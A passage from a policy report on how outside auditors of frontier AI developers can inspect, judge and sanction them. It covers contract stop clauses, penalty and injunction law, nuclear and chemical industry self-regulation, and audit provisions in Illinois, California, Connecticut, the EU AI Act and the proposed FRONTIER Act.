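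Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger September promise, which shows how a developer that has made several pledges can choose to be judged by the easiest one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This restriction is sensible if the problem is a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify if it is that managers ignored a warning.

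None of the terms that the two companies and their evaluators have announced lets an evaluator stop a release. Going to court would give an evaluator little additional power. If OpenAI locked Transluce out in the third week, Transluce could sue for breach of contract, but it would have no lost fee to recover, and the six weeks would be over long before a trial. If OpenAI only refused a request for further access, Transluce would have no claim, because the agreement leaves that decision to OpenAI.

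Short agreements also regularly let the developer choose a more lenient auditor. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on good relations with companies and that this shaped its early 2026 pilot. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option". METR may have needed this to get four rival developers to take part, but a body that hopes to sanction a developer cannot let it leave unnoticed.

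### A contract with a stop

A developer could go further and sign a contract under which certain findings would require it to stop. The invented developer whose staff had left 140 of 500 sampled alarms unreviewed for more than a week might agree to take the model off agent work if more than 5 per cent of sampled alarms wait longer than a day. The model would stay off that work until the auditor confirmed that staff had cleared the backlog. The auditor would use its power to inspect when it sampled the alarms, its power to judge when it found that 28 per cent were late, and its power to sanction when it sent the developer a notice.

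Businesses routinely sign contracts like this. Many bank loans let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower's debts exceed a stated ratio, and building contracts often let an independent engineer decide whether the builder has finished a stage and should be paid. Courts usually uphold the engineer's decision unless she acted dishonestly, made a gross error or decided something outside her remit. They would probably treat an AI auditor's order to stop similarly if the contract defined the trigger as clearly, but a word like "unsafe" would be too vague.

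Delaware law complicates contracts that give auditors authority over developers. Most large US technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, and under Delaware law the board of directors is supposed to run the company. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of an agreement that required the board of an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to get its founder's approval for most major decisions. The legislature amended the law that same year to let companies make such agreements with current or future shareholders. A narrow safety clause would probably be valid even if the auditor held no shares, because it looks more like an ordinary commercial promise than a transfer of control. An auditor could buy a share to be safer, but Anthropic, for one, wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

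The larger weakness is that a developer can break the contract and accept the consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer that could lose years of work to a stop can withdraw, reorganise itself, or move the work to a country the contract does not reach. The value of a stop therefore depends on what the auditor can get from a court when the developer ignores it.

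### Why courts limit private fines

American courts would probably refuse to enforce a large fine written into the contract, such as $50 million for releasing a model during a stop. Under the usual US rule, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the parties may fix damages in advance ("liquidated damages") only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large amount is an unenforceable penalty.

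Only the loss to the party to the contract counts. If the developer releases its model early, the auditor might lose $300,000 in fees and wasted work. A hospital that criminals attack with the model might lose far more, but it is not a party to the contract. A $50 million clause would thus be more than 160 times the auditor's loss. California law is somewhat more favorable to such clauses between businesses, since it presumes them valid and requires the party that objects to prove otherwise. Even there, the amount must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have anticipated when they signed.

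English law has been more flexible since the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* in 2015. Makdessi had sold a large stake in his Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, he lost the remaining instalments of the price under the contract, which could have been worth tens of millions of dollars. The court upheld the clause, even though the sum was not an estimate of the buyer's loss. A clause is now a penalty only if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and the buyer had a legitimate interest in protecting the goodwill it had paid for.

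The court decided a smaller case at the same time. Barry Beavis had stayed in a car park nearly an hour past its two-hour free limit, and the operator, ParkingEye, charged him £85. The court held that he had to pay because ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers, even though it had lost nothing by his staying.

An AI auditor resembles ParkingEye more than the buyer of an advertising group, because it would impose a charge on the developer to protect other people. An industry body whose purpose is to prevent accidents could argue for a substantial charge on the same basis. But Lords Neuberger and Sumption also wrote that the innocent party "can have no proper interest in simply punishing the defaulter." The body would have to show that the charge served to make developers comply and was not wildly excessive for that purpose. Two American companies could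 choose English law for their contract, but an American court asked to enforce the charge might still object on public policy grounds.

These rules fit Locke's distinction between compensation and punishment fairly well. A developer can agree to be stopped, but in American courts it mostly cannot give a private auditor the right to fine it.

### Deposits and injunctions

A deposit avoids part of this problem. Before it starts training a model, the developer might pay $50 million to a bank that holds the money for both sides. The bank returns it in stages as the auditor confirms that the developer has met each safety condition. If the developer ignores an order to stop, the bank keeps holding the remaining money, and the developer has to sue to get it back.

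A deposit changes who must go to court, but a judge can still find that it is a penalty. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), the buyer of land in Jamaica paid a 25 per cent deposit and then missed the deadline for the rest. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, ordered the seller to repay the deposit, less any real loss, because the customary amount was 10 per cent.

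The deposit is safer if it pays for something, such as compensation for people the model harms or the investigation and repairs after an incident. The contract could also give the developer a genuine choice between delaying a release and paying for a month of additional outside monitoring. The English rule on penalties covers only the consequences of breaking a contract, so it wouldn't apply to the price of an option that the contract allows, though judges look at what a clause does as well as its wording. The auditor should not keep the money, because it would then profit from finding a breach.

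An injunction, a court order to do or not do something, suits a safety stop better than a fine does. Courts grant injunctions mainly where money would be a poor remedy, so the auditor's difficulty in showing a financial loss, which defeats the fine, helps its case for an injunction. The auditor would still have to show that the breach would cause irreparable harm, and American judges also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The contract can help by stating in advance that an early release would cause irreparable harm. Delaware courts often accept such statements, but courts elsewhere may treat them as only one factor.

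A developer that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it for every day it continues. A public court can thus impose the heavy sanction that the auditor could not write into its own contract.

Timing is the main difficulty. A court can issue an emergency order within days, sometimes hours, but no order can recover a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once the developer has published them. The contract should therefore require the developer to give notice, perhaps two weeks before each release. It should also forbid a specific act, because judges are much more willing to order a company not to release a model than to supervise whether its monitoring is "adequate" for the next two years.

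### Trusts and special shares

A company's charter, its founding legal document, binds the company under any management. When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its owners feared that a buyer might interfere with its reporting. They created a single founders share that can outvote all the other shareholders if someone tries to take control. A separate company with independent directors holds that share. A developer could create a similar share for an auditor and require its holder's consent to release any model under a safety stop. If the managers released the model anyway, the holder could ask a court to block them.

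Anthropic and OpenAI both have outsiders, or partial outsiders, in their governance, but neither has an auditor with a veto. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. It could then sanction managers by replacing the directors above them, but this is a slow way to stop a release. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

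At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, they obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring. The coalition considers the most important concession to be a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. OpenAI made this commitment to two public officials with powers of their own, so it cannot drop it as easily as a pledge.

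The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, together with the board, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Transluce will send the committee its full, unredacted findings and can refer disputes over access to it. Beyond the right to publish, this gives Transluce a modest power to refer a case to a body that can delay a release.

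But the committee is less independent than it may sound. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. The other nine have duties to investors as well as to the mission. They may well take Transluce's findings seriously, but Locke would have said they were judging their own case.

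### From publication to contract to law

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers take these steps in order, starting with one that needs nobody else's agreement. The developer first publishes who inside and outside the company can stop a model, who can override them, and which person is responsible for each major decision. It also publishes how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team needed to check it, and a rule for what must be finished before the next step. Outsiders can then see if building gets faster while checking doesn't.

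The second step is a contract that gives the stop to an outside supervisor. It would cover a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting agents work outside a closed test environment

The supervisor could impose a brief emergency stop, which only a separate independent body could extend, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. The contract would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed it, as many treaties do, so that no company had to slow down alone. Insurers, cloud providers and customers could then make supervision a condition of doing business. The third step is a law to cover developers that never sign.

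Publishing first takes little effort and gives the later contract something to refer to. The minimum number of signatures also addresses the most obvious objection, that a careful developer would only lose ground to a careless one, although whether sanctions can hold among rivals at all is a harder problem. The proposal explains less well why a developer would move from the first step to the second. A company that has won praise for publishing a chart of its decision-makers has little reason to let an outsider make one of their decisions.

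Rosenbacke and colleagues rely mostly on analogies, which they concede are illustrations, not evidence. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their best precedent for a contract is the New York clearing house. Before the United States had a central bank, this association of banks examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But expulsion was a serious threat because the banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another every day, and a frontier developer needs nothing comparable from its rivals.

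### What nuclear operators and chemical companies achieved

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine and expel American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly all brokers to belong to that organisation, so they can't just leave. A voluntary AI body would be more like two older bodies, which produced very different results.

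American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, teams of inspectors visited each plant every year or two and graded it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The public never saw the grades, but the chief executives heard them in front of their peers at a yearly meeting, and they wanted to avoid getting a 5.

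INPO could also take its criticism past a company's managers to the board. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management. Within months the president had resigned and the chief executive had taken early retirement.

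Across the industry, the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO's members also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, which is what Rees's title refers to. They mostly sold electricity in separate regions and rarely competed, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Their joint insurer required membership, and they took INPO's warnings seriously partly because the federal regulator could close a plant. Even so, the regulator, not INPO, closed Peach Bottom.

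The chemical industry also organised after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India that killed thousands of people. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but they reported on their own progress. No outsider checked the reports, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

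Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care started with higher emissions than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began.

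This doesn't prove that joining made companies pollute more, since companies with bad records may have joined to repair their reputations. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Neither study found any sign that the promises alone reduced pollution. In the 2000s the association began requiring members to get outside certification.

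As with the nuclear operators, one AI developer's accident can turn the public and politicians against all of them. But like the chemical companies, AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. INPO could pass one plant's mistakes on to every other plant, but a joint AI body would constantly have to decide whether a safety lesson was also a trade secret.

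An industry body would also need to give its members a strong reason to avoid expulsion. The nuclear operators had an insurer that required membership and a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers could agree to cut off an expelled rival from computing power or customers, but that would risk an antitrust case. Insurers and large customers could independently choose to deal only with members in good standing. If they don't, a developer that dislikes a verdict can leave, and then only a government could make it comply.

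## Laws in force that give auditors a part in enforcement

Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that give AI auditors an official role, as the European Union did in its AI Act of 2024. Under the American laws, auditors mostly produce evidence that a state official or a court may act on. The EU goes further for certain products, such as face recognition software and many medical devices, by letting an outside assessor withdraw the certificate a company needs to sell them. Most duties in these laws begin in 2027 or later, so there is little experience yet of how they work.

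### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that California and New York already had similar rules on transparency and incident reports, but only Illinois makes developers hire an outside auditor.

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

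The auditor has fairly strong inspection powers. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents published under the act. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. An auditor that agrees to this could struggle to defend a disputed finding six months later.

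The auditor also judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. A framework is the developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as the security of model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

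Suppose the invented developer with the 140 late alarms had promised in its framework that staff would review every alarm within a day. An auditor that found the late alarms would probably have to report a material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. If the framework had allowed a month, the auditor might have found no deviation. The developer may also relax its promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois auditor therefore has little power over a developer whose framework promises too little.

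A separate section of the act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor does not have to check whether they did. The auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The act also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has few of these. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that a federal standards institute published in 2023. The first auditors will therefore have a lot of discretion over what counts as substantial compliance, and two of them could reach different verdicts on the same developer.

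### What follows from a bad audit in Illinois

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses the redactions but must describe and justify them. The two offices may ask for further access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The auditor sends nothing to the state, so it has no real power to refer a case.

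Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A court may impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, though a bad audit is not a violation in itself. An audit report that describes such a failure would give the attorney general much of the evidence needed for a case.

The act does not say how to count violations. If 140 late alarms count as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, which is trivial for a company of that size. If each alarm is a separate violation, the maximum is about $418 million. A court would probably be reluctant to count each alarm separately for a single lapse in monitoring, so publication may well hurt a developer more than the fine.

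The Illinois law gives neither the auditor nor the attorney general an express power to suspend a model. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers details such as the company's owners and contact information, so a developer with very poor audit results could still file one.

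Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the state agency finds the federal law equivalent. The federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Congress could still override the state's rules without requiring such audits, and the FRONTIER Act has made that more likely.

### California designates auditors but requires no audits

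Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 is chapter 179 of the California statutes of 2026, although some commentary says that it failed.

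The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mostly instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to prepare a system for designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what auditors have to submit to become IVOs, how it will choose among them, and when it will suspend or terminate a designation. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical skill, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

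No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. A developer that wants an audit will choose and pay the IVO. The law gives the IVO no right to inspect anything, so its access will depend on the contract, much as METR's does at Anthropic.

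If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, SB 813 makes the fact that the developer underwent an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer would presumably show the court a good report as evidence that it had been careful. But the person suing could ask for a bad report, and a developer that ignored one might be worse off than if it had never hired an auditor.

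Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. The January 2026 version would have let IVOs revoke a certification, so an auditor could have imposed a mild sanction itself. By June the bill proposed a seven-member state commission, which would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for safer systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written before a hearing on 1 July, describes this version and calls IVOs "super-auditors" because they would have judged whether a system went well beyond the legal minimum. Various technology trade associations opposed the bill.

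The January version of SB 813 would have let auditors discipline developers, but the final law has no commission, no two-level standard and no provision for certificates. An IVO could still write a certificate into its own contract and withdraw it after a breach, but California law would attach no penalty to the withdrawal. Only the state agency can revoke a status under the final law, and that status belongs to the auditor.

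AB 1405 applies the same idea to auditors that are not IVOs. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. In SB 813, this term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If it has the same meaning in AB 1405, an evaluator that only tests whether a model can help build a weapon may not have to register.

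A registered auditor must give the company a signed and dated report, avoid conflicts of interest, and leave its employees free to report wrongdoing. The public can complain to the agency about an auditor. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would be a heavy sanction after 2029, because it would end the auditor's right to do this work in California. An auditor that finds serious faults at a developer has no comparable sanction to impose.

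### Connecticut tries out certificates that count in court

Connecticut took up the idea that California dropped. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and companies may ask one of them to verify an AI model. The department must run the programme "within available appropriations", so it has no dedicated budget.

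An applicant proposes its own standard. For each risk it wants to cover, it must define an acceptable level, choose a way to measure the risk, set a target, and explain how it will check that models keep meeting it. The department then approves or rejects the applicant. This gives IVOs a larger part in making the rules than auditors have in Illinois, and five IVOs could produce five different definitions of acceptable risk. That may be useful in a pilot because the state can compare the definitions, but a company could also look for the IVO whose standard is easiest to meet.

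Each IVO must have procedures for suspending or revoking a verification, and for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data or intended use. An IVO can therefore inspect, judge and impose a sanction itself. The severity of that sanction depends on how much the developer benefited from the verification, which the law makes useful in one kind of lawsuit.

If someone sues a company for an injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the company may offer its verification as evidence, but only if the harm falls within what the state approved the IVO to check. A certificate about cyberattacks, for example, would not help a company whose chatbot had persuaded a user to hurt himself. The judge or jury can still find that the company was careless despite the verification. Verification has no effect on cases that the attorney general or a state agency brings, and the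 company is not allowed to mention it in them.

A company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something material, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The statute's wording is clumsy: its rules on evidence "shall not apply" to such a company. This means the court may not admit the certificate, according to an official analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

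The condition about corrections gives an IVO some power over a developer. Suppose an IVO tells a company to fix its chatbot's response to suicidal users, but the company decides the fix would cost too much and doesn't make it. If a user later dies, the company cannot rely on its certificate in a lawsuit over the death. A company that faces many such lawsuits might take the IVO's demand seriously. A frontier developer worried mainly about losing a race with its rivals probably would not, because the benefit is small and the programme is voluntary.

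The state can also revoke an IVO's approval, for example if a model it verified causes a harm the IVO claimed to check for and this exposes a serious flaw in its methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after it begins. Virginia has moved more cautiously. According to the Transparency Coalition, it told a legislative commission to study how the state might license IVOs, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

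### Which products need a notified body in the EU

For decades, the EU has let outside assessors decide whether certain products may go on sale. These assessors, called notified bodies, are organisations authorised by a member state, and are often private testing companies. The AI Act extends this arrangement to some "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers products with safety functions and software for sensitive purposes such as hiring, schooling and policing.

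Under Article 43 of the Act, companies assess their own systems for most of the sensitive purposes. For example, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements, but it signs its own declaration of compliance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may later extend outside assessment to these systems.

Biometric systems are the main exception. They include software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them by sensitive characteristics, or infers their emotions. A company that sells one may assess itself only if it fully follows official European technical standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it has to use a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

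AI inside other regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure for that product. An AI system that helps diagnose cancer would usually need assessment by a notified body anyway, and that body now also has to check the AI Act's requirements.

The original Act would have applied the rules for biometric and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both, partly because the technical standards and many of the notified bodies were not ready. The EU adopted the change in July 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according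 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The delay may reduce the role of notified bodies in biometrics. If the rules had applied before the standards existed, every company selling a biometric system covered by the rules would have needed an outside assessor. Once the standards are ready, companies that follow them completely will not need one.

### How a notified body takes a certificate away

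Suppose a company sells software that finds a lost passenger on an airport's cameras, but has not fully followed the European standards. The company chooses a notified body and applies for a certificate. The notified body reviews how the company manages quality, reads the technical documentation, and gets access to the data used to train and test the system. It can demand more evidence or run its own tests. If it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

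If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for a stand-alone system lasts at most four years. The company must get the notified body's approval for later changes that could affect compliance, and the body carries out periodic audits. If the system fails, the body refuses the certificate and gives its reasons, and the company may not put the system on the EU market.

Now suppose an audit in the second year finds that a software update has made the system pick out the wrong person far more often than its documentation states. Under Article 44, the notified body sets a deadline for the company to fix the fault. If the company misses it, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, whichever is proportionate. For example, it might restrict the certificate to well-lit indoor areas if the system still works properly there. The notified body does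 not have to ask a regulator or a court first.

This is the clearest case of an outside assessor imposing a serious sanction itself. A company whose certificate is withdrawn loses its legal route to new customers in 27 countries, a far greater threat than losing a voluntary certificate in Connecticut. The notified body cannot fine the company, but national authorities can, up to a maximum for most breaches of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These authorities can also order a company to recall a system it has already sold.

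Article 44 requires that an appeal procedure be available to the company, but it does not specify who hears the appeal or whether the certificate remains valid in the meantime. Certification bodies commonly have an internal appeals panel, and the company may then be able to go to a national court. These details matter because a small company could run out of money while it waits, and they may differ from one country to another.

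Article 45 makes it harder to escape a bad result by changing assessors. A notified body must tell the national authority about every certificate it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws, and must share negative results with other notified bodies that assess the same kind of system. It therefore has a duty to refer cases as well as a power to sanction. METR's pilot, by contrast, let developers leave without disclosing it.

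The EU arrangement has most of the protections that make delegated power easier to justify. However, notified bodies have a reason to be lenient, because they compete for customers and the company chooses and pays its own. A frontier developer might also never need a certificate from one. If it sells a general-purpose model and other companies use it to build the face recognition software, those companies need the certificate.

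### Outside experts and general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the frontier models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expands the office's enforcement role.

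Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Because the Commission chooses the experts, a developer cannot pick a lenient one or dismiss one after a critical report.

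Some of these experts may come from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can also send the office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. The office must consider the alert but does not have to act on it.

The experts can only report what they find. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the Commission can impose a fine, which under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to give the experts access.

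Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Developers also hire their own evaluators under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help them show compliance. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to let qualified outside evaluators test its riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. These evaluators cannot impose sanctions either, but a developer that ignored their warnings would have a weaker defence if the Commission later investigated.

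Outside experts thus examine general-purpose models while a public authority decides whether to stop a model or fine its developer, which is close to the division of labour that Americans preferred in the surveys by Gallup and Verasight. The drawback is that a clear expert warning has no effect if the Commission hesitates, perhaps because it fears a trade dispute with the United States. Article 44, by contrast, requires a notified body to act when it finds a faulty product.

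| Law | Who appoints the auditor | Powers | What follows from a bad finding | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Inspect and judge | Publication with redactions; the attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Inspect and judge, as far as the contract allows | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit in a lawsuit | IVO rules due by 1 January 2028; compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
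| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five IVOs that the state approves | Inspect, judge, and suspend or revoke a verification | Loss of a certificate that could help in an injury lawsuit | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | The company, from bodies that a member state authorises | All four | Loss of the certificate needed to sell the system | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
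| EU AI Act, experts on general-purpose models | The Commission | Inspect and judge | The Commission may restrict the model or impose a fine | 2 August 2026 |

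## Bills that would turn an auditor's finding into a government order

Under current American laws, an auditor that finds a dangerous model can report it but cannot get it stopped. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require licensed auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. A draft bill from Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge before suspending a model. Both bills would give private auditors less power than an earlier proposal would have.

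### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that legislatures know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. It proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would compete for clients, and every developer would have to hire one.

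Suppose the government required that no model give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One regulator might make its clients remove dangerous biology from their training data. Another might let them keep the data but hire biologists to try to get dangerous answers out of each finished model. If the second method worked as well and cost less, developers would move to that regulator.

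A regulator of this kind would write detailed rules, inspect its clients, and penalise those that broke them, for example by fining a developer or refusing to approve a model. Its strongest sanction would be to drop a client, because the developer could not then operate lawfully unless another regulator accepted it.

But because developers choose their regulator, regulators might also compete by being lenient. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences from regulators that fail. Checking results works better for frequent accidents, such as car crashes, than for catastrophes. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careless one have a 1 in 100 chance. There is about a 90 per cent chance that neither group causes one in ten years, so the government probably could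 not tell the two regulators apart by their results. It could count near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if it reliably heard about them.

### Who needs an auditor under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the licences and the competition but leaves nearly all the sanctions to the government. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer, which has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, much as in Illinois.

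Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, must retain a licensed IVO. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the yearly audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the IVO's work to judging the essay's argument.

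The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This could be very permissive. If an IVO expected a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, the model could pass despite a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. The people exposed to the disaster might not be the ones who benefit.

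To get a licence, an organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application must describe its tests, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find every part of this plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

A developer's duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence, so one who opposed regulation could prevent the duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the duty might begin in late 2028.

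### From report to suspension

The developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer may impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any important restriction in its report. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer, unlike in Illinois, cannot redact the government's copy.

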